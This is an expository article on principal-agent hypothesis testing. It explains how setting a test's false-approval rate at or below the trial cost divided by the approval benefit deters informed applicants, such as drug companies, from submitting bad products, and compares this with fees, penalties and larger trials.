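# Fixed error rates in hypothesis testing as a way to deter bad applications from informed applicants

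## Approval as a game between a regulator and an informed applicant

Hypothesis testing is a statistical procedure for deciding whether data are strong enough to abandon a default assumption. Drug regulators use it to decide which medicines companies may sell. A company runs a clinical trial, and a statistician calculates how likely results at least that good would be if the drug were no better than the existing treatment. The regulator approves the drug only if that probability, the p-value, falls below a limit, by convention 5%. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) points out that journal reviewers and managers in technology companies use similar tests to judge scientific claims or new systems.

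Statisticians have argued for decades about what, if anything, justifies the 5% error rate. One answer from economics starts with the applicants, who know things the regulator does not, pay for the trial, and can read the approval rule before deciding whether to apply. The economist Aleksey Tetenov set out the basic model in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014) and applied it to drug approval in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016).

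### The players and the order of moves

The model has two parties. The regulator sets the approval rule and decides, based on the evidence, whether to approve a product such as a drug or a school reform. The applicant decides whether to pay for a test and seek approval. The papers write the product's quality as θ. In the simplest version, θ measures how much better or worse the product is than what people use now, so zero means no improvement. A product is bad if approving it would make the regulator worse off.

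The applicant knows θ and the regulator does not. A drug company, for example, has its own earlier research, including preliminary results that nobody outside the company has seen. Perfect knowledge is a simplification that later versions of the model relax. Both sides know everything else: the trial cost c, the benefit b that the applicant gains from approval, and how trial results tend to vary with quality. The conflict arises because the applicant gains b from approval even when the product is bad.

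The game then runs in four steps.

1. The regulator announces a rule that assigns approval or refusal to every possible trial result.
2. The applicant, who knows θ and has read the rule, decides whether to spend c on a trial.
3. If the applicant pays, the trial produces data. Luck enters here, since a poor drug can have a good trial and a good drug a poor one.
4. The regulator applies the rule.

If the applicant doesn't apply, both sides get zero. If it does apply, it spends c on a trial before anyone sees a result. If the trial fails, the applicant loses c and the regulator gets zero. If the trial succeeds, the applicant gets b − c, and the regulator gains or loses depending on the quality of what it approved.

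Step 2 depends on what the applicant expects to happen in step 4. The models therefore assume that the regulator commits to the announced rule and keeps to it after seeing who applies and what the data show. This makes the interaction a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits publicly and the others respond. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models drug approval this way on the ground that regulators must generally tell applicants the criteria before applicants can act on them. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026), the applicant commits too. The researcher must declare the treatments and the trial design before any data exist, and so cannot report only the favorable results. American rules on trial registration require much the same.

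### Errors, size and power

The null hypothesis, the default assumption that the data must overturn, is that the product is bad. The regulator can err by approving a bad product (a type I error, or false approval) or by refusing a good one (a type II error).

The size of a test, written α, is the highest probability that a bad product passes. A drug that is slightly worse than the standard treatment will pass more often than one that is much worse, so the borderline case determines the size. Power is the probability that a given good product passes, and it is higher for better products.

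Take a test with 5% size and 80% power, and suppose that 1,000 products go through it, of which 200 are good and 800 are borderline bad. On average the results look like this:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good products | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Bad products | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The prior is the probability that a product is good before anyone looks at the evidence, here 20%. The posterior is the probability that it is good given the evidence. For an approved product, the posterior is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so 20% of approved products are bad, even though only 5% of bad products win approval. Statisticians call the 20% figure the false discovery rate, and people often confuse it with the size of the test, which is the 5% figure.

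The test's size would stay at 5% whatever mix of products applicants submitted, but the posterior probability that an approved product is ineffective depends on that mix. In an example from Bates and colleagues with the same size and power, ineffective drugs outnumber effective ones twenty to one, and 56% of the approved drugs are ineffective.

### A convention without a derivation

In classical testing, the statistician first caps a test's size, or false positive rate, usually at 5%, and then looks for the most power among the tests that meet the cap. Tetenov calls this structure lexicographic, meaning that no gain in power, however large, justifies even a slightly higher size.

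Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who introduced the theory in 1933, defended tests as "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep their users from being wrong too often in the long run. Clinical trials customarily accept a 5% chance of a type I error (a false approval) and a 10 to 20% chance of a type II error. Neyman and Pearson's aim is reasonable, but it doesn't imply the 5% figure or explain why preventing false approvals should take priority. The econometrician Charles Manski, a long-standing critic, finds no rationale for either error rate in the theory of testing. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, adds that tests don't account for how much patients lose from a mistake, so approving a drug slightly worse than standard care counts as the same error as approving one that is much worse.

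Statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald set out in 1950, treats a statistical problem as a game against nature, where "nature" means whatever fixes the true quality of the product. The statistician sees noisy data, chooses an action and suffers a loss that depends on the action and the truth. The average loss at a given true quality is the risk of the statistician's rule. No rule has the lowest risk at every quality. Approving every product, for example, minimizes risk when the product is good but leads to large losses when it is bad. The statistician therefore needs a way to weigh the risk at one quality against the risk at another.

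A regulator can choose a decision rule by putting a prior on quality and minimising the average risk, which is equivalent to computing a posterior and choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. Another option is the minimax rule, which minimises the worst-case risk. Wald thought minimax reasonable when the statistician has no prior. Many regulators are in roughly that position, so minimax looks like the natural candidate.

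The minimax criterion fails badly here because it leads the regulator to refuse every application, regardless of the data. If the status quo is worth zero, the regulator's expected payoff from a product of quality θ is θ multiplied by the probability of approval. A product with θ = −10 and a 5% chance of passing gives an expected payoff of −0.5. A stricter test that cuts the chance to 0.1% raises the payoff to −0.01, which is still below zero. Refusing everything gives exactly zero in every case. Minimax judges each rule only by its worst case, and the worst case for any rule that sometimes approves is a bad product. The good products lost by refusing everything therefore don't affect the comparison.

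Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* derives this result for a simple trial that counts successes and failures. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) also derives it for problems in which even unlimited data would not show whether a policy helps. The statistician Leonard Savage had seen the difficulty by 1951 and called the minimax rule "ultra-pessimistic".

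### How heavily must false approvals weigh?

Savage's alternative was to minimise the worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between what the regulator achieved and what someone who knew the product's true quality would have achieved. Refusing a good product now produces regret, so the regulator can no longer avoid losses by keeping the status quo. If the regulator is equally concerned about both errors, minimax regret amounts to approving whatever did better in the trial, by however small a margin. A product with no effect will do better half the time, so this test has a size of 50%, far above the usual 5%. Herbert Simon had recommended much the same rule in 1945.

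To get from 50% to 5%, the regulator must weight false approvals more heavily by some factor K. The required K depends on how one measures the loss from a mistake.

Suppose first that the loss is K for every false approval and 1 for every wrongful refusal, whatever the size of the mistake. A barely good product passes with probability close to α, only slightly more often than a barely bad one. The highest chance of a wrongful refusal is therefore about 1 − α, and the highest chance of a false approval is α. The minimax rule equalizes the two worst-case expected losses, so Kα = 1 − α, which gives α = 1/(K + 1). A 5% test is minimax when K = 19, and a 1% test when K = 99.

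Flat penalties are hard to defend, for the reason Manski gives. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) solves the version of the problem in which losses instead grow in proportion to the mistake. In that version, a 5% test requires the regulator to weigh losses from false approvals about 102 times as heavily as losses from wrongful refusals, and a 1% test requires a factor of about 970.

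The 102 comes from comparing the largest expected loss from refusing a good product with the largest from approving a bad one. If we measure effects in standard errors, the typical size of the chance error in a trial's estimate, a 5% test approves when the estimate exceeds about 1.64. Among good products, the expected loss is largest when the true effect is about 1.45. The regulator refuses such a product some 58% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.84. Among bad products, the expected loss is largest when the true effect is about −0.42. Such a product passes only about 2% of the time and does little harm when it does, so the expected loss is around 0.008. The regulator must multiply the second loss by roughly 102 to make the two equal. Borderline products determine the size of the test but barely affect this comparison, since approving one by mistake does almost no harm.

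Ordinary caution implies much smaller factors than these. Tetenov calculates that a regulator who weighed losses from false approvals three times as heavily as losses from false rejections would use a test at the 34% significance level.

Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, show that Wald treated hypothesis testing as a special case of his decision theory. They also show that one can recover the usual test from a much milder asymmetry between the two errors by ignoring wrongful refusals of products whose benefit falls below some minimum worth detecting. With 5% size and 80% power at that minimum, the implied weight on wrongful approvals relative to wrongful refusals is 20% divided by 5%, or 4. They regard whether the loss function is sensible as still in dispute and don't take a strong position on it.

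Still, the same 5% test corresponds to a weight of 4, 19 or 102, depending on how the analyst assigns losses to mistakes, so it is hard to believe that anyone chose 5% by weighing the errors. The weights seem more likely to have been derived from the 5% convention. Even a regulator who sincerely held one of these weights would have a reason to run a particular test, but no reason to cap false approvals first and consider power afterwards.

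### When the pool of applications depends on the rule

All these calculations treat the quality of the product under review as fixed. This is reasonable in a game against nature, because relaxing the approval threshold doesn't change how good a given drug is, but it can greatly change which drugs companies choose to test.

Hossain and colleagues prove that for any p-value threshold, there is a minimum quality at which applying is profitable. This minimum falls as the regulator loosens the threshold, so applicants submit weaker candidates.

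If the regulator replaces the 5% test in the table with the 50% test that minimax regret recommends, and the same 1,000 products turn up, it approves 199 of the 200 good ones and 400 of the 800 bad ones. Whether that is a good trade is debatable if the bad products are only marginally bad. But a bad product now has a 50% chance of approval, and people who would never have paid for a trial under the 5% test may well pay for one under the 50% test. If the number of bad products rose from 800 to 8,000, the regulator would approve 4,000 of them alongside the same 199 good ones.

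The number 8,000 is invented, but there is reason to fear a similar one, because good ideas are scarce and bad ones are easy to produce. Tetenov remarks that anyone could come up with thousands of educational reforms while knowing that they have no merit. The regulator cannot learn how many such proposals are waiting by counting past applications, because the existing test has deterred an unknown number of them. A prior based on past applications therefore describes only the pool of applications submitted under that test.

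This changes what minimax recommends. Against nature, the regulator could guarantee a payoff of zero from bad products only by refusing everything. When applicants must pay for the trial, the regulator also gets zero if the owner of a bad product decides not to apply. It can deter that owner by making a bad product's chance of passing so low that the expected benefit of approval is less than the cost of the trial. The regulator can then still approve good products, and its worst-case payoff is no lower than if it refused everything.

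## How a low false approval rate deters bad applications

The chance of passing that keeps the owner of a bad product away depends on two numbers, the trial cost and the approval benefit.

### The break-even chance of approval

An applicant who knows its product's quality can work out its chance of passing the announced test. Call that chance A. With probability A the applicant gains b − c, and with probability 1 − A it loses c. Its average profit is

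A(b − c) − (1 − A)c = Ab − c.

A risk-neutral applicant, one that cares only about average profit, applies when Ab exceeds c, or equivalently when A exceeds c/b, the break-even chance of approval. Similarly, a $10 lottery ticket with a $1,000 prize is worth buying only if more than one ticket in a hundred wins.

The regulator doesn't know A for a particular applicant, because A depends on quality. But it controls the size of the test, α, which is the highest value A can take for a bad product. The deterrence condition is α ≤ c/b. When it holds, a bad product's chance of approval is no higher than the break-even chance, so nobody with a bad product profits on average from applying. At exact equality, the owner of a borderline product is indifferent. Bates and colleagues assume that such an owner doesn't apply, while Tetenov states the basic result with a strict inequality.

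The condition explains two features of classical testing that are hard to justify with ordinary decision theory. First, classical testing caps the false approval rate before considering power. Above the cap, deterrence fails, and the regulator faces as many bad products as people choose to submit. Second, the cap limits the probability of a false approval regardless of the harm done, which Manski criticized. Probability is the right quantity to limit for deterrence because the owner of a bad product decides whether to apply based on its chance of approval, not the harm to patients.

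A better product may also earn more, so Tetenov lets the benefit vary with quality. As long as the benefit never falls as quality rises, b should be what the applicant would earn from a product exactly as good as the status quo. Using the sales of a highly effective drug for b would usually make c/b look too small and the required test too strict.

### A $10 million trial

Bates and colleagues illustrate the condition with two types of company, one with an ineffective drug and one with an effective drug. Each company knows whether its drug is effective. A trial costs $10 million, and the test has 5% size and 80% power.

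If applying costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million, a company needs a 10% chance of approval to break even. A company with an ineffective drug has a 5% chance, worth $5 million on average, so it would expect to lose $5 million by applying and stays out. If approval is worth $1 billion, the break-even chance falls to 1%. The same 5% chance is now worth $50 million on average, so the company expects to gain $40 million and applies. With these companies applying, ineffective drugs make up 56% of approvals when they outnumber effective ones twenty to one.

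Bates and colleagues then reduce the false approval rate to 0.5%. An ineffective drug's chance of approval is now worth $5 million, and its owner again expects to lose $5 million. They do not say what happens to effective drugs. If trial results follow a normal distribution and the trial stays the same size, the chance of approving an effective drug falls from 80% to about 46%.

| Approval benefit | Size | Average profit, ineffective drug | Average profit, effective drug |
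|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | −$5 million | $70 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | $40 million | $790 million |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | −$5 million | about $454 million |

Companies with effective drugs still apply under the stricter test, but more of them fail. A size of 1% would have been enough to make ineffective drugs unprofitable and would have left the power at about 56%. The regulator loses ten percentage points of power by making the test stricter than necessary.

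### Why deterrent rules are minimax

Tetenov proves that any rule meeting the deterrence condition is minimax for the regulator. Such a rule guarantees the regulator a payoff of at least zero, as refusing every application would. No rule can guarantee more, because the regulator never gains from a bad product. The proof holds for any pattern of trial results, provided the regulator and the applicant both know how results vary with quality.

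Bates and colleagues prove the converse for a broader class of contracts, in which the evidence can also determine how much profit the applicant may earn. Only contracts that make bad products unprofitable have the best possible worst case. They reason that the regulator's gain from a good product is limited, so enough bad applications will outweigh it.

Suppose a test approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones, and the benefit of approving an effective drug is ten times the harm of approving an ineffective one, the ratio Bates and colleagues use for severe diseases. Each effective drug that enters a trial then brings the regulator 8 units of benefit on average, and each ineffective one does 0.05 units of harm. If more than 160 ineffective drugs enter trials for each effective one, the regulator does worse than if it had refused every drug. For milder diseases, Bates and colleagues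 put the benefit at four-sevenths of the harm, which lowers the threshold to about nine. A minimax regulator won't accept this risk, though a regulator with a prior on the pool of applicants might accept some of it.

### Choosing among deterrent rules

The minimax criterion alone doesn't determine which test to use, because refusing every application is still minimax, and so is a test with a size of one in a million. Tetenov therefore also requires the rule to be admissible, or undominated, which means that no other rule does at least as well at every quality and better at some quality.

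This step assumes that the data have the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that the higher the trial result, the more it favors a better product over a worse one. Suppose a trial's estimate has a standard error of 1, and one product has a true effect of 1 while another has no effect. A result of 0 is about 0.6 times as likely under the better product as under the worse one, a result of 1 is 1.6 times as likely, and a result of 2 is 4.5 times as likely. Normally distributed estimates always have this property. It would fail in a trial where extremely high scores came mostly from recording errors, because an extreme score would then be weaker evidence than a moderately good one.

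When the property holds, the regulator needs to consider only cutoff rules, which approve every result above some level. The argument goes back to work by Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin in 1956. If a rule approves some low results and refuses some higher ones, the regulator can refuse some of the low results and approve some of the higher ones instead, keeping a borderline product's chance of passing the same. Higher results are relatively more common for good products, so this swap raises every good product's chance of passing and lowers every bad product's chance. Good applicants then have more reason to apply, and bad ones have less.

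Tetenov picks the cutoff rule under which a borderline product passes with probability c/b. Bad products are then less likely to pass than a borderline one and good products more likely, so the applicant breaks even at the same quality as the regulator. Owners therefore apply if and only if their products are good.

No other cutoff can dominate this one. With a lower cutoff, borderline products and even slightly bad ones have a better than break-even chance of approval. Owners of the slightly bad products then apply, and the regulator loses on them. With a higher cutoff, slightly good products fall below break-even, so their owners stay away, and better products pass less often. The regulator gains nothing in return, because owners of bad products were already staying out. In the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) describes this test as the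 only rule that is both minimax and admissible.

For an estimate that follows a normal distribution with standard error σ, a product with no effect exceeds a cutoff T with probability 1 − Φ(T/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting this equal to c/b and solving for T gives

T = σΦ⁻¹(1 − c/b).

Tetenov's 2014 draft misprints the cutoff as σΦ⁻¹(c/b), which has the wrong sign. At c/b = 5%, the misprinted cutoff is −1.64σ, and a regulator using it would approve 95% of products with no effect. The corrected formula agrees with Viviano and colleagues' formula applied to a single claim. It is equivalent to approving when the p-value is below c/b.

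The cutoff rises slowly as the stakes grow. It is 1.28 standard errors when approval is worth ten times the trial cost, 2.33 at a hundred times, and 3.09 at a thousand times. Even a moderate cutoff makes an applicant's return depend heavily on how good the product is. When the trial costs 5% of what approval is worth (c/b = 5%), a product one standard error worse than the status quo returns, on average, about 8 cents for each dollar spent on the trial. A product with no effect returns exactly a dollar, and one that is two standard errors better returns almost $13.

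A fixed 5% test can therefore be too strict for one product and too loose for another. In a second example from Bates and colleagues, an effective drug has a true effect of one standard error. If approval is worth five times the trial cost, a company breaks even with a 20% chance of approval. The effective drug would pass a 5% test about 26% of the time and a 20% test about 56% of the time. Companies with ineffective drugs stay out either way, so the 5% test rejects 30 more of every 100 effective drugs without preventing any false approvals. If the regulator tightened the test to 3%, the effective drug's chance would drop to about 19%, and its company would also stay out. Hossain and colleagues worry about this kind of loss for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases and often bring in little revenue relative to their cost.

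If approval is instead worth fifty times the trial cost, the break-even chance is 2%. The 5% test then fails to deter a company with an ineffective drug, because the company gets back, on average, two and a half times what it spends.

### Nominal and observed error rates

If the rule works, nobody tests a bad product. The size of the test is the probability that a bad product would be approved if someone did test one, so the regulator cannot check it by counting mistakes among approved products.

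In the $10 million example with a $100 million benefit, the test has a nominal false approval rate of 5%, but only companies with effective drugs apply, so no ineffective drugs are approved. The refused drugs are the 20% of effective drugs that had unlucky trials.

A regulator that finds no bad products among its approvals can't conclude from this that its test is stricter than necessary and can be relaxed, because the record would be equally clean at any size up to c/b. The regulator has to look at the costs and benefits to know how close it is to the point where bad applications become profitable. Tetenov therefore describes the test as a deterrent, meant to make applicants act on what they know rather than to infer the product's quality from the data. Real applicants are often unsure about their products, so some bad ones reach the trial stage.

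### What the condition assumes

The argument has five main premises: the regulator knows c and b, it keeps to its announced rule, the data are honest, each payment of c buys one attempt, and the applicant pays before seeing the result. With the $10 million trial, a $1 billion benefit and a test of exactly 1% size, the owner of a borderline product expects to break even, so the failure of any premise determines whether applying is profitable.

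If the regulator underestimates the benefit of approval, it sets the false approval rate too high. If approval turns out to be worth $2 billion, an ineffective drug is worth $10 million on average to its owner. Applicants therefore have a reason to exaggerate their costs and understate their expected sales. A regulator that knows only a range for each number can still deter all applicants with ineffective products by setting the rate at the lowest plausible cost divided by the highest plausible benefit, but it will then refuse more good products than it needs to.

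The cost also depends on which trial the applicant chooses. Bates and colleagues note that someone trying to get a placebo approved would prefer a small trial, which costs less and gives more variable results. If the regulator bases its 1% size on the usual $10 million cost and the applicant runs a trial for $2 million, the bad application makes $8 million on average. Tetenov shows that the condition still deters bad applicants who can choose their trial design, provided the regulator computes c/b from the cost of the chosen design. It is an open question whether that rule is also admissible when applicants can choose their design freely.

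A low false approval rate is hard to commit to, because once it deters bad applications, the regulator has a reason to abandon it. Suppose a drug narrowly fails its trial. The regulator can reason that the owner of a bad drug would never have paid for the trial, so this one must be good, and approving it would help patients. The same reasoning applies to every drug that fails. If applicants expect the regulator to reason this way, the owners of bad drugs will apply too, because they are sure of approval. To keep deterring them, the regulator has to refuse drugs that it has good reason to think are beneficial. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, build this commitment into their model by forbidding the regulator to change its threshold after publishing it.

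Dishonest or selective data raise a bad product's chance of passing above the test's nominal error rate. An applicant who measures five independent outcomes and reports only the best has a 4.9% chance of passing a 1% test with a worthless product. That chance is worth $49 million, which leaves an average profit of $39 million after costs. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, assume that applicants can choose whether to take part but cannot alter the test's outcome. They consider this realistic where applicants register their experiments in advance or an outside party verifies the data collection. Otherwise, the regulator would have to set the test based on a bad product's chance of passing after manipulation, which it may not know.

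Repeated attempts do no harm if applicants pay the full cost of each one. Tetenov notes that an applicant who loses money on average from one trial also loses money on average from ten. Owners of good products may find it worthwhile to try again after an unlucky result, and the regulator has no reason to object to that.

A fixed p-value threshold can fail to deter bad applications when an applicant pays only once, keeps collecting data and checks the p-value after each new patient. If the applicant can continue for as long as it likes, a drug with no effect will eventually pass any such threshold. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study applicants who pay a single entry cost and then stop whenever they choose. Deterring bad applications in this setting requires that no stopping strategy be profitable with a bad product.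 The paper proves that, when the applicant collects its reward at the end, this holds exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. An e-process is a running score of the evidence whose average is at most 1 for a bad product, whenever the applicant decides to stop.

For a bad product, the probability that an e-process ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. The regulator can therefore approve a product when its score first reaches b/c, which is 100 in the example. A bad product's chance of approval is then at most c/b, or 1%, however long the applicant continues, so the original condition holds again for applicants who can watch their data come in.

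The last premise is that the applicant pays for the trial whether or not it succeeds. If it paid only after approval, a failed trial would cost it nothing, and any chance of passing would be worth taking. A subsidy has a milder effect. If a public grant covers half of the trial, the applicant risks only $5 million, and the regulator must halve the size of the test to 0.5% to deter it. A non-refundable application fee strengthens deterrence by adding to c. If the company already has the data from a study it ran for another purpose, its remaining cost is close to zero and hardly any test will deter it.

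An applicant who can abandon a trial partway also risks less than its full cost. Suppose half of all bad products show such poor results at the midpoint that their owners give up and save $5 million each. The average outlay on a bad product falls to $7.5 million. If the abandoned products had almost no chance of passing anyway, the break-even chance of approval falls to about 0.75%, and a test with a 1% false approval rate no longer deters bad applications.

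### Applicants who dislike risk

The derivation also assumed that applicants care only about average profit. Most companies dislike risk to some degree, so the deterrence condition is stricter than necessary. Applying with a bad product is a gamble that probably loses c and occasionally wins a large amount. If the gamble makes no money on average, a risk-averse applicant will turn it down, because it would prefer to get the average outcome for certain, which is no better than not applying. Bates and colleagues make this argument formally using Jensen's inequality. The condition deters risk-averse applicants even if the regulator doesn't know how risk-averse they are.

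Shi and colleagues work out where the true break-even point lies. The applicant compares costs and benefits in utility, a measure of how much it values each level of wealth, and the break-even chance is

[u(W) − u(W − c)] / [u(W + b − c) − u(W − c)],

where W is the applicant's initial wealth and u is its utility function. The numerator is the utility it loses when a trial fails, and the denominator is the difference in utility between approval and refusal. For a risk-neutral applicant the expression reduces to c/b.

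Risk aversion can greatly raise the chance of approval that a small company needs before it will apply. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common way to represent risk aversion, a company worth $50 million that faces the $10 million trial and the $1 billion benefit needs a chance of about 6.8%. A company worth $10 billion needs only about 1.05%, close to the risk-neutral 1%. A test size of 1% is therefore much stricter than necessary for the small company and about right for the large one. Some companies with good products will also decide not to apply because of the risk.

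The protection disappears for applicants who seek risk. A start-up close to bankruptcy may do so because its owners keep the profits while its creditors bear much of the loss. If the owners stand to lose only $4 million of the $10 million trial cost, they break even at a 0.4% chance of approval. With a false approval rate of 1%, they will apply even with a product they know to be bad.

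## Fees, penalties and later detection as alternatives to a stricter test

If a regulator's test fails to deter bad applications, the regulator can make the test stricter, raise the cost of applying, or reduce what the owner of a bad product gains from approval.

Suppose every applicant pays a non-refundable fee F. Suppose also that when a bad product wins approval, its faults come to light with probability d and cost the owner a loss L in fines, damages or lost sales. The owner then pays c + F to enter, and approval is worth b − dL on average. Applying with a bad product does not pay when

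α(b − dL) ≤ c + F.

Without a fee or a later loss, this is the original condition α ≤ c/b.

With the $10 million trial, the $1 billion benefit and a 5% test, the owner of an ineffective drug expects to gain $40 million by applying. A fee of $40 million removes that gain. An expected loss of $800 million after approval also removes it, because approval is then worth only $200 million, and a 5% chance of that only covers the $10 million trial cost. The later loss has to be twenty times the fee because only one in twenty ineffective drugs is approved and can incur it.

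The regulator could also demand a larger trial. The table compares the options, assuming that trial costs rise in proportion to the number of patients, results are normally distributed, and nobody wrongly penalizes an effective drug.

| Way of deterring | Size | Chance that an effective drug passes | Average profit, effective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter test | 1% | 56% | $554 million |
| Fee of $40 million | 5% | 80% | $750 million |
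| Expected later loss of $800 million | 5% | 80% | $790 million |
| Trial costing $50 million | 5% | over 99.9% | about $950 million |

A company with an ineffective drug just breaks even in every row. On these numbers, the stricter test is the worst option both for companies with effective drugs and for the patients who need them.

### Replacing the test with a payment

If a fee allows a looser test, a large enough fee might make the test unnecessary. Tetenov analyzes this extreme case, assuming that applicants know exactly how effective their products are, choose how much to spend on evidence, and earn more from better products. The regulator approves anyone who spends b(0), the applicant's benefit from a product with no effect, regardless of the data.

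Suppose a drug with no effect would earn $1 billion, a slightly worse one $950 million and a slightly better one $1.05 billion. If applicants must spend $1 billion, the owner of the worse drug would lose $50 million by applying and so stays out, while the owner of the better drug would gain $50 million and so applies. Only good products enter, and all of them are approved. A hypothesis test can't do better, because it sometimes refuses good products.

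This comparison includes only the regulator's payoff. If the company spends $1 billion on a trial that nobody uses, society loses most of what the company gains from approval. A fee would be less wasteful, since the regulator could spend the money on something else.

When all products would earn the same once approved, a payment alone cannot separate good from bad, so Tetenov gives the data a small role. The 2014 draft still requires applicants to spend the full benefit of approval, so even a good product loses money on average if it has any chance of refusal. Requiring slightly less fixes this. If approval is worth $1 billion, the regulator could require applicants to spend $995 million, approve each one outright with probability 99%, and otherwise apply a test of size 50%. On average, a product with no effect would break even, and the effective drug from the table would make about $5 million.

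Payment alone works much less well when applicants are unsure how good their products are. In another of Tetenov's examples, put in dollars, approval is worth nothing to a company with a harmful product, $100 million to one with a useless product and $1 billion to one with a good product. Suppose the regulator approves anyone who spends $100 million. A company that gives its drug a 20% chance of being good and an 80% chance of being harmful expects $200 million from approval, so it pays. The regulator then approves the drug without seeing any data, although a trial might have shown both the company and the regulator that it was harmful.

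### Good applicants that a fee keeps out

A more modest fee can keep out good products that earn little. Suppose an effective drug for a rare disease would bring in $55 million if approved. If the trial costs $10 million and has 80% power, the company expects a profit of $34 million. A $40 million fee turns this into an expected loss of $6 million, so the company stays out. The fee has no offsetting benefit in this market, because a company with an ineffective drug would already expect to lose about $7 million under the 5% test.

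The regulator could set a separate fee for each market, equal to αb − c where that is positive and zero elsewhere. It would then need to know b, as it does when it chooses the size of a test. Bates and colleagues note that a company may know the size of its market from its own research when the regulator does not, so they propose letting the evidence determine how much profit the company may earn. With a 5% test, underestimating the benefit by $1 billion makes the fee $50 million too low. If the regulator relied on payment alone, the same mistake would make the payment $1 billion too low.

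Fees also favor companies with cash. The small, risk-averse company in the earlier example would have to risk its entire $50 million on a $10 million trial and a $40 million fee, so it would not apply unless approval were certain. Under a 1% test with no fee, it would apply with an effective drug, because the drug's 56% chance of approval is well above the 6.8% the company needs to justify applying. Outside investors could advance the money, but they may know as little about the drug as the regulator does.

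Refunding the fee on approval solves part of the problem. A deposit of about $42 million would deter ineffective drugs as well as the $40 million fee does, since their owners would lose it 95% of the time. The owner of an effective drug would lose it only 20% of the time, at an average cost of about $8 million. The company with the $55 million drug would therefore apply, but the small company would still have to find the cash for the deposit.

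A regulator can also lower c and raise b to encourage good products. Tetenov cites the Orphan Drug Act, an American law that tried to reduce trial costs and raise the benefit of approval for drugs against rare diseases. Both changes also make bad applications more attractive. The break-even chance of approval for the $55 million drug is 18%, so c and b can change somewhat before a 5% test stops deterring bad applications. If the law halved the cost and doubled the benefit, the break-even chance would fall to about 4.5%, and a 5% test would narrowly fail to deter them.

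### Asking for larger trials

A larger trial raises the cost of applying, as a fee does, but it also provides more information about the drug. In the table, the $50 million trial has five times as many patients as the $10 million one, so its standard error is less than half as large and an effective drug almost never fails. But a larger trial also uses up real resources, takes longer and exposes more patients to a drug that may not work.

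The regulator can let companies choose between trial designs by setting the test size at c/b for each one. It can then offer a 1% test to companies that run the $10 million trial and a 5% test to those that run the $50 million trial. A small company can take the cheaper trial, and a company that can afford the larger one has a strong reason to choose it. Tetenov proves that no other rule dominates this one when there are two designs, applicants may hold any beliefs about their products, and the more expensive design is more precise and costs less than half of what approval is worth.

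Min (2023), in *Screening for experiments*, studies a regulator that doesn't know which trials a company can run. Neither side knows the product's quality, and the regulator cannot charge fees. It commits in advance to a rule that depends on both the type of trial and the result. To get better trials, it may have to commit to decisions that look wrong once the data arrive. For example, it might refuse a drug with good results from a small trial, so that companies capable of a large trial don't choose the small one. Depending on the trials available to each type of company, the best rule may include such decisions, or the regulator may do better to settle for weaker trials and decide correctly on the results.

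Bates and colleagues contrast their model with work in which someone can secretly affect the trial's outcome. Sylvain Chassang, Gerard Padró i Miquel and Erik Snowberg's *Selective Trials* (2012) is about the participants in a trial rather than the sponsor. A farmer who doubts that a new seed works may not bother to tend it, and the seed then looks worse than it is. The paper proposes letting participants reveal how much they value the treatment, for instance by paying for a higher chance of receiving it. Researchers can then separate the treatment's own effect from the effect of the extra effort people make because they believe the treatment works. This makes the evidence more informative, but it does not deter a sponsor who knows the product is bad.

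### Losses after approval

A later penalty spares small companies the upfront payment and, if nobody makes mistakes, costs the owners of good products nothing. But the penalty needed to deter a company may be more than the company can pay. If half of all ineffective drugs are eventually exposed, an expected loss of $800 million requires a penalty of $1.6 billion, which is more than the drug's profit. A company that began with $50 million, spent $10 million on the trial and then earned $1 billion has at most $1.04 billion to lose. The penalty can deter that company only if the chance of exposure is at least 77%.

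Withdrawing the product is also a penalty. If monitoring always exposed an ineffective drug by the time it had earned a fifth of its $1 billion, withdrawal would cost the company the other $800 million, which is just enough to deter the application. If monitoring caught only half of ineffective drugs, the expected loss would be $500 million even with withdrawal on the first day of sales, which is not enough. Withdrawal that early would still allow a 2% test in place of a 1% test, which raises an effective drug's chance of approval from 56% to about 67%.

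Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations for American drug approval omit several such losses. Patients may sue, insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with marginal evidence, and a company may damage its reputation with consumers, insurers and regulators. The calculations also omit extra evidence that the regulator may demand, which would lower α. All of these make a bad application less profitable than calculated, by an amount that depends on the company. Tetenov's model is a single game with no reputation at stake, so it fits a start-up with one drug fairly well but is a poor fit for a large company that will apply again next year.

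Exposing an ineffective drug can also be harder than exposing a dangerous one, because many patients who take a useless drug recover anyway. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) report in *Regulation with Experimentation* that drugs are difficult to monitor in practice after approval, which prevents timely withdrawals. American courts have also treated similar products differently. In 2008 the Supreme Court sided with the manufacturer in a case about medical devices, but in 2009 it ruled that approval does not protect a drug's manufacturer from product liability lawsuits under state law.

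Liability can discourage good products as well. In Henry and colleagues' model, the company has no private information and learns about its product alongside the regulator. If the company receives the full social benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm from a bad one gives it the right incentives. But much of the benefit of a drug goes to patients and to people they might have infected. A company that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit tests too little and gives up too early. Henry and colleagues therefore recommend liability when a product's benefits to others are small, and lenient approval without liability when they are large.

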